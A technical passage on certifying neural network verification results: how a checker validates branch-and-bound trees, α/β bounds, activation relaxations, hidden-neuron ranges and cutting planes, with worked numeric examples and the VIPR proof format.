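With many input coordinates, let the linear function be a·x + c. An input x can violate the property only if a·x + c ≤ 0. For each coordinate i, let m be the smallest value that the other terms of a·x can add up to within the box. Every possible violation satisfies aᵢxᵢ + m + c ≤ 0, so xᵢ is at most (−c − m)/aᵢ if aᵢ is positive, and at least that value if aᵢ is negative. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a single linear constraint, these limits give the smallest box that contains every remaining input.

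The checker can treat such a clip as an input split with one child already closed. In the example, the cut point is 0.2, the parent's line closes the child x < 0.2, and the child x ≥ 0.2 stays open. The verifier has to round the cut point in the direction that makes the remaining box larger. The nearest 32-bit number to 0.2 is slightly too high, so a box starting there leaves out inputs at which the line is still negative, though only by about a billionth.

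For each clip, the log must include the linear function, the new limits, and the α and β values that make the function valid. These values belong to an inner node, so a verifier that clips boxes has to save data for inner nodes as well as leaves. Zhou and colleagues recommend splitting a box first and then clipping both children with the parent's function, which lets one entry serve both.

After a neuron split, the verifier can also remove inputs that never belonged to the case. If the case requires z ≥ s and some linear function stays above z, then any input where that function is less than s has z < s and belongs only to the sibling case. For z ≤ s, the verifier uses a linear function that stays below z.

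In the example, z2 ≥ 0 clips the box to x ≥ 0.5, and z1 ≤ 0 clips it to x ≤ 0. No x satisfies both limits, so the leaf with both signs is empty. For each clip, the log has to record the neuron, the side and the linear function. The verifier computes the linear functions once at the start and reuses them, so the certificate can store each one once.

A verifier could turn clipping off whenever it writes a certificate, but the search would be much longer. On a benchmark of neural controllers, Zhou and colleagues needed 142 million cases to verify 40 properties without clipping. Clipping the boxes reduced this to 66 million. Using the same constraints to tighten the intermediate bounds as well reduced it to 5.3 million.

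### Properties with several conditions

A classifier with ten classes is robust if the correct class beats each of the nine others, which gives nine conditions joined by "and". If the verifier merges them into a single minimum, coverage works as before. But it can also bound each condition separately and close some earlier than others. The theorem then has to hold for each condition, so the nodes where the verifier closed the first condition, f1 > 0, must cover the whole input set, and so must the nodes where it closed the second, f2 > 0, and likewise for the rest.

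Suppose the property is "f1 > 0 and f2 > 0", but the verifier proves only f1 > 0 on the left half of a box and only f2 > 0 on the right half. Every leaf has a positive bound, but the leaves prove neither condition on the whole box. The same leaves would completely prove "f1 > 0 or f2 > 0". The log therefore has to record which condition each bound proves, and the checker has to read the "and" and "or" from the property file, not from the certificate.

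Clipping makes it easier to mix the conditions up. Zhou and colleagues describe clipping a box jointly with the linear functions of all conditions joined by "and". Suppose the function for f1 is positive when x < 0.2 and the function for f2 is positive when x > 0.6. Clipping one shared box with both leaves [0.2, 0.6], but nothing has proved f2 > 0 at x = 0 or f1 > 0 at x = 0.8. Joint clipping is sound for conditions joined by "or", because a violation must then break all of them. For "and", each condition needs its own clipped box. The code of α,β-CROWN may well keep the conditions separate, but a checker should not depend on that, so the log should record which condition each clip relies on.

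### Cases that nobody closed

If time runs out while some cases are still open, the answer should be "unknown". A certificate can enforce this rule even if the verifier's code breaks it.

The log should mark every new case as open until the verifier splits it or records a bound that closes it. If a timeout, a memory error or a faulty filter drops a case, its node stays in the tree without children or a proof, and the checker rejects the certificate. This check catches even a single lost case, whereas SoundnessBench missed large losses.

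An unfinished tree is still useful. The theorem shows that the property holds for every input in the closed leaves, so it remains to be proved only for the inputs in the open nodes. Another run, or a different verifier, can continue from there.

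## Why can a leaf's bound be checked without trusting the search that found it?

Once the checker has confirmed that the leaves cover every case, it must check that the bound on each leaf is valid and above zero. The verifier found these bounds with an optimiser that adjusted the α and β values on a GPU. If the intermediate bounds are correct, every α between 0 and 1 and every β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound on the leaf, and a poor choice only makes the bound weaker. The check therefore does not depend on how the optimiser worked, or even on whether it finished.

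The certificate can therefore list the final α and β values for each leaf, and the checker recomputes the bound from them in one backward pass.

### The backward pass with splits

The worked example had one hidden layer and no splits. In a deeper network with n linear layers, hidden layer k computes hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), starting from the input h₀ = x, and the output is f(x) = Wₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ. After neuron splits, a leaf consists of the original input box and a list of constraints, each requiring z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 for one neuron.

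The backward pass carries an inequality

f(x) ≥ a·hₖ + c

that holds for every input in the leaf. Here a is a list of coefficients, one for each neuron in layer k, and c is a single number. At the start, k is n − 1, a is Wₙ, c is bₙ, and the two sides are equal. Three steps then move the inequality back by one layer:

1. Replace every ReLU with a line, using the table below.
2. For each neuron that the verifier split to z ≥ 0, subtract βz. For each neuron that it split to z ≤ 0, add βz. Every split has its own β ≥ 0.
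3. Substitute z = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ and collect terms, which gives a new a and a new c.

| Neuron in this leaf | What replaces a·ReLU(z) |
|---|---|
| On: l ≥ 0, or split to z ≥ 0 | a·z |
| Off: u ≤ 0, or split to z ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, with a ≥ 0 | a·αz |
| Unstable, with a < 0 | a·u(z − l)/(u − l) |

Wang and colleagues write the same round with matrices. Let D be a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's slope from the table (1, 0, α or u/(u − l)). Let S be a diagonal matrix with −1 for a split to z ≥ 0, +1 for a split to the other side, and 0 for no split. The new coefficients are (aD + βS)Wₖ. The round adds (aD + βS)bₖ to the constant, and also adds −a·ul/(u − l) for every neuron that uses the chord. Dropping βS from both expressions gives ordinary CROWN.

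When the pass reaches the input, the inequality reads f(x) ≥ a·x + c. If the box has centre m and half-width rᵢ in coordinate i, the smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is

a·m + c − Σ rᵢ|aᵢ|.

This number is the leaf's bound. Computing it takes one multiplication per input coordinate and no search.

Step 1 already treats a split ReLU as exactly linear, but step 2 is still needed because the last step minimises over the whole box, including inputs outside the leaf. In the leaf z2 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ 0 of the worked example, both ReLUs are on and f(x) = x − 0.4. Its smallest value on the box is −1.4, at x = −1, but the leaf contains only inputs from 0.5 upwards. *Closing the Loop* explains that bound propagation handles each neuron independently, so it cannot pass on a split constraint by itself.

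The β term compensates for this. Subtracting βz raises the right-hand side where z is negative, which is outside the leaf, and lowers it where z is positive. A suitable β removes the false minimum outside the leaf and lowers the minimum inside it only a little, if at all.

### Every permitted choice gives a valid bound

**Theorem.** Suppose l ≤ z ≤ u for every hidden neuron, stable or unstable, and every input in the leaf. Then, for any α values in [0, 1] and any β values of at least 0, the backward pass computes a lower bound on f(x) for every x in the leaf.

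**Proof.** Take any x in the leaf and follow the inequality backwards from the output. It starts as an equality.

Step 1 preserves the lower bound because no replacement increases a term. For a neuron that is on or off, its range or its split fixes the sign of z, so the replacement is exact. For an unstable neuron with a ≥ 0, the line αz is at most ReLU(z), so a·αz is at most a·ReLU(z). If a < 0, the replacement uses the chord, which is at least ReLU(z). Multiplying by a reverses the inequality, so the new term is again at most the old one.

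Step 2 also keeps the inequality true. Since x lies in the leaf, −βz ≤ 0 for a neuron split to z ≥ 0, and βz ≤ 0 for a neuron split to z ≤ 0. Adding these terms therefore cannot increase the right-hand side.

Step 3 replaces expressions with equal ones. After the last round, f(x) ≥ a·x + c. Since x is in the box, a·x + c is at least its minimum over the box.

The β values are Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalty for violating each constraint. Instead of enforcing the constraints, the verifier adds these penalties to the objective and minimises over the whole box, which is easier. For any nonnegative β values, that minimum is never higher than the true minimum on the leaf. This result is called weak duality. Finding the β values that give the highest bound is a separate maximisation problem, and the verifier may stop working on it at any time.

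In practice the optimiser stops early. Wang and colleagues gave theirs 20 steps, and Shi and colleagues allowed up to 50 per case. When the optimiser also adjusts the α and β values behind the intermediate bounds, the problem is no longer concave, so the optimiser can get stuck at a mediocre solution. The values at every step still give a valid bound.

The leaf with f(x) = x − 0.4 shows how much freedom this leaves. Subtracting β(x − 0.5) gives (1 − β)x − 0.4 + 0.5β, so the bound is

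0.5β − 0.4 − |1 − β|.

The bound reaches its maximum of 0.1 at β = 1, but it is above zero for every β between 14/15 (about 0.933) and 1.2. An optimiser that stopped at β = 0.98 would get a bound of 0.07, which also proves the property. For the same reason, the verifier can round the multipliers before recording them.

### What the checker must not take from the certificate

The checker must check that each multiplier is within its allowed range, because a value outside it can produce a false bound. Suppose f(x) = 0.5 − x on the box from −1 to 1, and the leaf requires x ≥ 0. With β = −1, step 2 adds x instead of subtracting it, and the lower bound becomes 0.5, even though f(1) = −0.5. An α of 2 is also invalid, since it would require ReLU(1) to be at least 2.

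The checker can either reject invalid α and β values or repair them. It can replace an α with 0 if the value is missing, is NaN or lies outside [0, 1], and it can do the same with an invalid β. The resulting bound is valid by the theorem, and the leaf passes if that bound is still positive.

It must also work out for itself which line each ReLU needs. The choice depends on the sign of a coefficient, and the β values from later layers can change that sign. Consider a deeper network on the same box, with z3 = ReLU(x) − 0.5 and f = ReLU(z3), in a leaf that requires z3 ≥ 0. The third neuron is on, so after step 2 the inequality is

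f(x) ≥ (1 − β)·z3 = (1 − β)(ReLU(x) − 0.5).

The coefficient of ReLU(x) is positive when β < 1, so the bound must use the lower line, and negative when β > 1, so it must use the chord. At β = 2, the right-hand side is 0.5 − ReLU(x). If the checker kept the lower line with α = 0, it would get a lower bound of 0.5, which is wrong because f is 0 at x = 0.5, a point in the leaf. The chord gives −0.5, which is valid but too loose to be useful. A verifier could easily cause this error by saving the lines it chose before updating β.

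The safest rule is for the checker to read only the α values, the β values and the intermediate bounds from the certificate, and to recompute everything else. The certificate may contain the verifier's own bound for comparison, but the proof doesn't need it. The checker in TorchLean, a framework by George and colleagues for the proof assistant Lean, similarly recomputes the range of each node in the network from the node's inputs and compares it with the range in the certificate. It accepts a certificate range that is wider than the recomputed one, because the wider range is still sound, but rejects a narrower one unless it can prove that range in some other way.

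The checker also does much less work than the verifier did. Wang and colleagues note that, for fixed β, a pass has the same asymptotic complexity as a plain CROWN pass. The checker runs one pass and computes no gradients, whereas the optimiser needed a pass and a gradient at each step.

### The four leaves of the worked example

Splitting on z2 and then on z1 gave four leaves, one of which contains no inputs. The table shows the backward pass for each leaf. The box is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 for all of them.

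| Leaf | f after replacing the ReLUs | Bound with β = 0 | Multiplier | Bound with this multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z2 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ 0 | x − 0.4 | −1.4 | β = 1 on z2 | 0.1 |
| z2 ≥ 0, z1 ≤ 0 | 2x − 0.4 | −2.4 | β = 2 on z2 | 0.6 |
| z2 ≤ 0, z1 ≥ 0 | 0.6 − x | −0.4 | β = 1 on z2 | 0.1 |
| z2 ≤ 0, z1 ≤ 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |

Every multiplier that the table leaves out is zero. For the first leaf, the checker computes

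(x − 0.4) − 1·(x − 0.5) = 0.1.

For the third, the constraint points the other way, so the checker adds the term:

(0.6 − x) + 1·(x − 0.5) = 0.1.

In both cases x cancels, so the minimum over the box is the constant, which equals the true minimum of f on that leaf. No α appears because every neuron in these leaves is fixed on or off. Wang and colleagues use this situation to show that their method is complete. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the bound is concave in β, so gradient ascent can reach the exact minimum.

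The second leaf is the empty one, and the ordinary bound is enough to close it:

(2x − 0.4) − 2·(x − 0.5) = 0.6.

The checker accepts an empty leaf when its bound is positive. It doesn't need to detect that the leaf is empty, and the certificate doesn't need a special kind of entry for such leaves.

The bound of 0.6 isn't the minimum of anything, and the verifier could have made it as large as it liked. With β = 202 on z2 and β = 200 on z1, the result is

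(2x − 0.4) − 202·(x − 0.5) + 200·x = 100.6.

Raising both multipliers by t adds t/2 to the bound, so the bound can grow without limit. This happens because the constraints contradict each other, since adding x ≤ 0 to 0.5 − x ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0. Wang and colleagues detect empty cases by watching for a lower bound that rises above a value f is known to take. If their optimiser stops before that happens and the bound is still below zero, the verifier splits the empty case again, which wastes time but is otherwise harmless.

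### A shorter proof of the same property

Two leaves are enough, as the cut at x = 0 showed. Splitting on z1 alone gives the same two leaves. If the verifier keeps the range −1.5 ≤ z2 ≤ 0.5, the second neuron stays unstable in both leaves, and the lower line replaces it.

For z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU is on:

f(x) ≥ 0.6 − x + 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.6 − α + (2α − 1)x.

At α = 0.5, x cancels and the bound is 0.1. For z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU is off:

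f(x) ≥ 0.6 + 2α(x − 0.5).

At α = 0 the bound is 0.6. Both values of β are zero, so this certificate consists of two signs, two values of α and the range of each neuron. Each leaf has its own α, and neither value would work in the other leaf. Using α = 0.5 on the side z1 ≤ 0 gives a bound of 0.1 + x, which falls to −0.9 at x = −1, and using α = 0 on the side z1 ≥ 0 gives a bound of −0.4.

Splitting on z2 alone does not improve the root bound of −0.15, because it keeps the chord of the first neuron, which made that bound too low. For z2 ≥ 0, the pass gives f(x) ≥ 1.5x − 0.9, and the best multiplier, β = 1.5, raises the bound to −0.15. For z2 ≤ 0, the pass gives f(x) ≥ 0.1 − 0.5x, and the best multiplier, β = 0.5, again leads to −0.15.

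This assumes that the verifier still uses −1 ≤ z1 ≤ 1 after the split. If it derived z1 ≥ 0.5 from z2 ≥ 0, the first neuron would be on in that leaf and the bound would reach 0.1. But the tighter range would need its own justification, as all intermediate bounds do.

### The same proof as a linear program

The linear programming solvers in older verifiers can produce proofs closely related to α and β. The linear program for a leaf treats the inputs, the pre-activations and the ReLU outputs as separate variables. It minimises f subject to the layer equations, the box, the split constraints and, for each unstable ReLU with output h, the inequalities h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

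To prove a lower bound, one multiplies each inequality by a nonnegative number and each equation by any number, then adds the results. If all the variables cancel, the sum gives a bound on f. The dual linear program is the problem of finding the multipliers that give the highest bound.

Wang and colleagues show that β-CROWN computes such a sum. Each β is the multiplier of a split constraint. Each α sets how the proof divides a ReLU's coefficient a between the two lower inequalities when a is positive: h ≥ z gets the multiplier αa and h ≥ 0 gets (1 − α)a. Their sum is a·h ≥ a·αz, the lower line multiplied by a. If a is negative, the chord gets the multiplier |a|. In the two-leaf proof, the second neuron had a coefficient of 2 and α = 0.5, so both lower inequalities had a multiplier of 1.

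When the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best α and β reach exactly the optimum of the linear program. This is strong duality, and it concerns only how tight the bounds can get. A checker relies only on weak duality, but strong duality means that a certificate of α and β values can prove everything the linear program could prove on the leaf.

It also has an advantage over a plain list of multipliers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the conditions that a checker tests in such a list. Suppose the constraints are Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables, and the goal is to prove g·v ≤ d. The multipliers λ must satisfy

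- λ ≥ 0,
- λᵀA = gᵀ,
- λᵀb ≤ d.

The second condition is one equation for every variable in the network, and multipliers from a floating-point solver will rarely satisfy all of them exactly. With α and β, the equations hold automatically, because the backward pass computes the remaining multipliers so that the hidden variables cancel, and taking the worst case over the input box accounts for any coefficients left on the inputs. In the first leaf, β = 0.98 left a coefficient of 0.02 on x. A strict test of the equations would have rejected that proof, whereas taking the worst x in the box only loosens the bound by 0.02.

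At each leaf, Marabou's certificates store a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that combines the constraints into a contradiction. In the example from *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, the vector combines five equations into −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, where x₁ and x₂ are inputs and b₂ is a pre-activation. Within the permitted ranges, the left-hand side is at most −2, so it cannot equal 0.

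A bound from β-CROWN becomes a Farkas vector if we also assume that the property fails. In the first leaf, a violation would mean x − 0.4 ≤ 0, and the split requires 0.5 − x ≤ 0. Adding these inequalities, each with weight 1, gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false. The weight on the split constraint is the β from the table.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The theorem uses only the fact that, over the range [l, u], the lower line never rises above ReLU and the upper line never falls below it. The same backward pass therefore works for any activation function with two such lines. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule, which uses the lower line for positive coefficients and the upper line for negative ones.

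For ReLU, the checker validates a lower line by confirming that α lies in [0, 1]. For a curved function, it must confirm that the line stays on the correct side of the curve. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) defines a valid relaxation by this requirement and notes that the slopes and offsets depend on l and u.

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) states that it is convex for z < 0 and concave for z > 0. If the whole range of z is on the convex side, any tangent is a valid lower line and the chord between the end points is a valid upper line. On the concave side, the chord is the lower line and any tangent is a valid upper line.

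If the range contains zero, only some tangents are valid lower lines. The tangent at a point t ≤ 0 stays below the curve on the convex side. On the concave side, the gap between the curve and the line is itself a concave function, so its smallest value is at one of the ends, 0 or u. We already know the gap isn't negative at 0, so the checker only has to compare the line with the curve at u.

For −2 ≤ z ≤ 2, σ(2) is about 0.881:

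- The tangent at t = −1 reaches about 0.859 at z = 2, so it is a valid lower line.
- The tangent at t = −0.5 reaches about 0.965, so it is not.

The test for the upper line is symmetric, with a tangent point t ≥ 0 and a comparison at l. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, the same test covers tanh.

For a sigmoid, the adjustable number is the tangent point or, equivalently, the slope. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) uses the slope, computes the offset from the point where the line touches the curve, and restricts the slope to a permitted range. That range changes with l and u, unlike the interval [0, 1] for ReLU. If u rises from 2 to 3, the tangent at −1 reaches about 1.055 at 3, where the sigmoid is only about 0.953, so a line that was a valid lower bound before the change no longer is. A checker has to test each line against the range that the leaf's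 proof uses.

The checker also needs guaranteed lower and upper bounds on e⁻ᶻ, because its value is usually irrational. TorchLean can get these bounds from Arb/FLINT, an external library for rigorous numerical computation, but the library then becomes part of the trusted base.

### Sine, GELU and other split points

The sine has several peaks and troughs on a wide range. Shi and colleagues first try the line between the two end points. If that line isn't a valid bound, they use a tangent and find the permitted tangent points by binary search. They also use binary search for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to find the permitted tangents for the lower line when the range contains zero.

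The checker doesn't have to repeat these searches. The gap between a smooth curve and a line is smallest either at an end of the range or where their slopes are equal. For the line pz + q under the sine, these points are l, u and the finitely many z between them where cos z = p. If the sine is at or above the line at all of these points, the line is a valid lower bound on the whole range.

Splits at a point s other than zero need a small change to the β term. For a branch with z ≤ s, the pass adds β(z − s), and for a branch with z ≥ s it adds β(s − z). A middle branch gets one term for each end. These terms are at most zero inside their branch, so the proof still holds. If a verifier left out the constant βs, the terms could become positive inside the branch and the bound could be false.

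The multipliers help considerably on such networks. On three image classifiers with sine activations, Shi and colleagues verified 64, 37 and 25 of 100 selected problems with β, but 49, 28 and 15 without it. The 2024 version of their method takes its split points from a precomputed table, built by minimising the area between the upper and lower lines. A bad entry would slow the search but would not invalidate the proof.

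### Products

Transformers and some recurrent networks also multiply two values that both depend on the input. Let x and y be these values, with x between x₋ and x₊ and y between y₋ and y₊. Because x − x₋ and y − y₋ are both at least zero, so is their product, and expanding it gives

xy ≥ y₋x + x₋y − x₋y₋.

Doing the same with x₊ − x and y₊ − y gives

xy ≥ y₊x + x₊y − x₊y₊.

Each right-hand side is a plane that never rises above the product. Shi and colleagues mix the two planes with weights α and 1 − α, and any α in [0, 1] gives another valid plane. Two upper planes come from inequalities that pair the lower end of one range with the upper end of the other, such as (x − x₋)(y₊ − y) ≥ 0. The checker can rebuild all four planes from the ends of the two ranges, so a product needs no tangent points or exponentials. The test on α is the same as for ReLU.

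The checker needs a rule like this for every operation in the network. Ladner and colleagues list sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, max pooling and average pooling among the operations that auto_LiRPA supports. If the checker has no rule for one of the network's operations, it has to reject the certificate, even if the verifier's bound was right.

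## What else does a leaf's bound depend on?

The proof that any permitted α and β give a valid bound assumed that l ≤ z ≤ u for every hidden neuron. The verifier also computed those ranges, and a single wrong one can make a leaf's bound false even if every α and β is permitted. Many runs also rely on cuts, and some rely on answers from a commercial optimiser. The checker can accept a leaf only if the certificate justifies every range, cut and optimiser answer that the leaf uses.

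### Every hidden range needs its own proof

The worked example has one hidden layer, so its ranges follow directly from the input box. To see what happens in a deeper network, let f feed a third neuron:

z3 = 0.6 − ReLU(z1) + 2·ReLU(z2), F(x) = 0.7 − ReLU(z3).

The property is now F > 0. Since f lies between 0.1 and 0.6 on the box, the true minimum of F is 0.1. The verifier needs a range for z3 before it can bound F, and it finds one by treating z3 as the output:

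1. For the lower end, it repeats the root calculation for f. With α = 0.25 on the second neuron, z3 ≥ −0.15.
2. For the upper end, it bounds −z3 from below. The signs flip, so ReLU(z1) gets its lower line αx and ReLU(z2) gets its chord (x + 1)/4. The result is −z3 ≥ −1.1 + (α − 0.5)x, and α = 0.5 gives z3 ≤ 1.1.
3. The chord of the third neuron is then 0.88(z3 + 0.15), so F ≥ 0.568 − 0.88·z3.

On the whole box, the last line gives a bound of only −0.4, but splitting on z2 is enough. In the leaf z2 ≤ 0, z3 = 0.6 − ReLU(z1), and setting α = 0 gives the upper bound 0.6. In the leaf z2 ≥ 0, z3 = 2x − 0.4 − ReLU(z1), and setting α = 1 gives the upper bound x − 0.4, which is at most 0.6. Both leaves therefore have the bound 0.568 − 0.528 = 0.04.

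The first neuron has α = 0.5 in the proof of z3 ≤ 1.1, α = 0 in one leaf and α = 1 in the other. Wang and colleagues point out that, in general, each bound on a hidden neuron has its own α and β values, independent of those for the output. The number of values grows with the square of both the depth and the width of the network, so they let neurons in the same layer share values. Sharing makes the ranges somewhat wider, but they remain valid.

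If the certificate listed z3 ≤ 0.3 instead of z3 ≤ 1.1, the same calculation would give 0.2 in both leaves, twice the true minimum, even though every α would still lie between 0 and 1. The checker therefore has to recompute each hidden range, starting with the first layer, before using it in a later layer.

The checker could compute the ranges without stored α values by setting them all to zero. The ranges would be valid but wider. In the example, z3 would lie between −0.4 and 1.6, and the bound on both leaves would drop to −0.1, so the checker would reject a correct proof. The verifier should therefore save, for each range, the α values from the optimiser step that produced it.

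### Proofs that depend on each other

Wang and colleagues' formula for hidden ranges bounds each neuron using only the splits in earlier layers, so it is enough to check the layers in order. But a split on a later neuron also restricts the earlier ones. If a verifier uses that split to tighten their ranges, there can be two ranges where each is used to justify the other.

Another small network takes an input −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and computes z1 = x, z2 = −x and z3 = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 0.5. Since z3 = |x| − 0.5, the leaf z3 ≥ 0 contains the inputs from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.

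- Suppose z2 ≤ 0. The second neuron is off, and the chord of the first is (x + 1)/2. Subtracting 2·z3 gives x ≥ x − 2·(x/2) = 0, so z1 ≥ 0.
- Suppose z1 ≥ 0. The first neuron is on, and the chord of the second is (1 − x)/2. Subtracting 2·z3 gives x ≥ 0 again, so z2 ≤ 0.

Each step is correct, but both conclusions are false at x = −1, which belongs to the leaf. A checker that tested each range while assuming all the others would accept them. To prevent this, the certificate should number its bounds, and the proof of each bound should use only those with lower numbers. A tightened range gets a new number instead of overwriting the old range.

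### Shared and refreshed ranges

A verifier can compute the hidden ranges once, on the whole box, and use them in every leaf, or it can recompute them after each split. Wang and colleagues' printed algorithm for β-CROWN optimises the ranges again for every new batch of cases, but they found this too slow in their experiments. Instead, they computed the ranges once at the root and afterwards changed only those of the neurons they split. The bounds were looser, but the verifier got through many more cases, which was better for most models. Their code supports both modes, so the log should record which one the verifier used.

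Shared ranges are easier to certify because a range that holds on the whole box also holds on every part of it, so the certificate needs only one set of proofs for all the leaves. The changed range of a split neuron needs no proof, because the split sets the new limit of zero.

Refreshed ranges hold only in the case the verifier computed them for and in any cases it later splits from that one. The proofs of these ranges may use the β values of the splits made so far. In the example, both leaves have z3 ≤ 0.6. If the verifier recomputes the chord with this limit, the bound on each leaf rises from 0.04 to 0.1, but each leaf then needs an extra proof that z3 ≤ 0.6.

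The certificate should attach every refreshed range to a node of the tree, and the checker should let a leaf use only ranges from its own path to the root. Otherwise a bookkeeping error in a GPU batch could give one case the ranges of another. Storing a range at an inner node also lets all the leaves below it share one proof.

When the input is split, the root's ranges remain valid on the smaller boxes, but chords built from them are as loose as they were at the root. Much of the benefit of splitting the input comes from recomputing the chords from tighter ranges.

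### Cuts

α, β and good ranges still treat each ReLU separately, which limits how tight the bound can get. A cut can link several neurons, even in different layers. Many cuts use an indicator for each unstable neuron, written s here, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. With h for the ReLU's output, the neuron then satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s must be 0 or 1, these inequalities describe the ReLU exactly, and verification becomes a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If s can take any value from 0 to 1, the inequalities are equivalent to the two lower lines and the chord. A cut such as s1 + s2 ≤ 1 removes some of the fractional combinations that this second version allows.

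*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to use cuts on a GPU. Its method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a nonnegative multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for a split. For a cut c·v ≤ d, where v contains pre-activations, ReLU outputs and indicators, the pass adds γ(c·v − d), where γ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. This term is at most zero wherever the cut holds, so the bound is valid for any such γ if the cut is valid. The calculation does not check the cut, so an invalid cut can produce an invalid bound.

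The checker also has to set s to 0 or 1 for every neuron that the leaf has split. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) extended the GCP-CROWN formulas to account for this in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, noting that the original formulas could give incorrect results when a cut contained the indicator s of a split neuron.

### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

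GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs. Zhang and colleagues chose it because Gurobi could not export cuts. They turn off CPLEX's branching, so it only looks for cuts on the original problem. Those cuts hold in every leaf. CPLEX runs on the CPU while the GPU splits cases, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive.

On 100 properties of a small image classifier, cuts reduced the average number of branches from about 208,000 to 2,600 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. Turning cuts off to get a simpler certificate could therefore make the tree about 80 times larger.

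CPLEX's input includes the inequality h ≤ u·s for each unstable neuron, so its cuts rely on the hidden ranges. The checker therefore has to confirm the ranges first, then the cuts, and then the leaves. To confirm a cut, it needs the steps CPLEX took to derive it, but GCP-CROWN uses only the final inequality, which doesn't show those steps.

One remedy is to treat the cut as a property to verify. For a cut c·v ≤ d, the verifier can use its own branch and bound to try to prove that d − c·v ≥ 0 for every input, and write a certificate as usual. This could be slow for a cut that involves many neurons, but the verifier only has to prove the cuts that have a positive multiplier in some leaf. It can drop the others without changing any bound.

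### Cuts from closed cases

CPLEX does not scale to large networks. Zhou and colleagues report that it could not even solve the first linear program within 200 seconds on image classifiers with 5 to 30 million parameters. Their method, BICCOS, derives cuts from the cases the verifier has already closed.

In the original worked example, the leaf z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 has a bound of 0.1, so it contains no violation. Any violation must therefore have a different combination of signs, which BICCOS expresses as

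s1 − s2 ≤ 0.

In general, the sum of the indicators of the neurons split to "on", minus the sum of those split to "off", is at most the number of "on" neurons minus one.

This cut is true only of inputs that violate the property. At x = 0.25, for example, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so s1 − s2 = 1, which breaks the cut. With such cuts, a positive result for a leaf means that the leaf contains no violation that satisfies the cuts. The number is no longer necessarily a lower bound on f throughout the leaf.

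That is enough if the cuts are ordered so that each one's proof uses only earlier cuts. If a violation existed, it would satisfy the first cut, because the verifier used no other cuts to close the case that this one excludes. It would then satisfy the second cut, whose proof uses at most the first, and so on through the list. It would also lie in some leaf, where the bound rules it out.

The argument fails if the cuts have no order. Suppose the verifier derived the cut s1 ≤ 0 by closing the case z1 ≥ 0 using the cut s2 ≤ 0, and derived s2 ≤ 0 by closing the case z2 ≥ 0 using s1 ≤ 0. A violation at x = 0.8, where both neurons are on, would break both cuts, so neither proof would rule it out. This can't happen if the verifier adds cuts one after another, but a log that lists only the final cuts would not show that it did.

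The order matters in practice because BICCOS uses earlier cuts to prove new ones. A cut made directly from a leaf rarely helps elsewhere in the same tree, since the signs of the other leaves already satisfy it. BICCOS therefore drops the splits that seem to contribute least and bounds the resulting larger case, with the known cuts included. If the bound still proves the property, the shorter list of splits gives a stronger cut. The certificate must contain the α, β and γ values from this second bound, because the values for the original leaf don't prove the stronger cut.

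Before the main search, BICCOS also grows several small trees that split the neurons in different ways. A cut from one tree can help close cases in all of them. BICCOS then discards every tree but one and keeps the cuts. The certificate must keep the proof of each closed case whose cut is still in use. It doesn't need the rest of the discarded trees, because a cut relies only on the case it came from, not on whether the tree covers every case.

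A BICCOS cut is therefore easier to certify than a CPLEX cut, because the checker can already test the cut's proof the same way it tests a leaf's. If the property has several conditions joined by "and", the checker must also confirm that the cut and the leaf concern the same condition.

### How VIPR records cuts and branching

A proof format for mixed-integer programs already exists. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, introduced VIPR, in which a file states the problem and then lists inequalities for a checker to confirm one by one. Each line gives one of four reasons:

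- **Assume.** The line introduces an inequality as an assumption, such as s1 ≤ 0 for one side of a branch.
- **Combine.** The line is a sum of earlier lines with suitable multipliers, as in a proof from a linear program.
- **Round.** If every variable in an inequality is a whole number with a whole-number coefficient, the constant can move to the next whole number. For example, x ≥ 1/4 becomes x ≥ 1.
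- **Unsplit.** If the same inequality follows from s ≤ 0 and from s ≥ 1, it holds without either assumption.

VIPR needs no separate tree, because assumptions and unsplitting record the branching. For the BICCOS cut from the worked example, the problem in the VIPR file includes 0 ≤ s1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ s2 ≤ 1 and f ≤ 0. The constraint f ≤ 0 is the assumption that the property fails.

| Line | Inequality | Reason | Depends on |
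|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | s1 ≤ 0 | assume | A1 |
| A2 | s1 ≥ 1 | assume | A2 |
| A3 | s2 ≤ 0 | assume | A3 |
| A4 | s2 ≥ 1 | assume | A4 |
| C1 | 0 ≥ 1 | combine, with the multipliers of the closed leaf | A2, A3 |
| C2 | s1 − s2 ≤ 0 | combine C1 with s1 ≤ 1 and s2 ≥ 0 | A2, A3 |
| C3 | s1 − s2 ≤ 0 | combine A4 with s1 ≤ 1 | A4 |
| C4 | s1 − s2 ≤ 0 | unsplit C2 and C3 on A3 and A4 | A2 |
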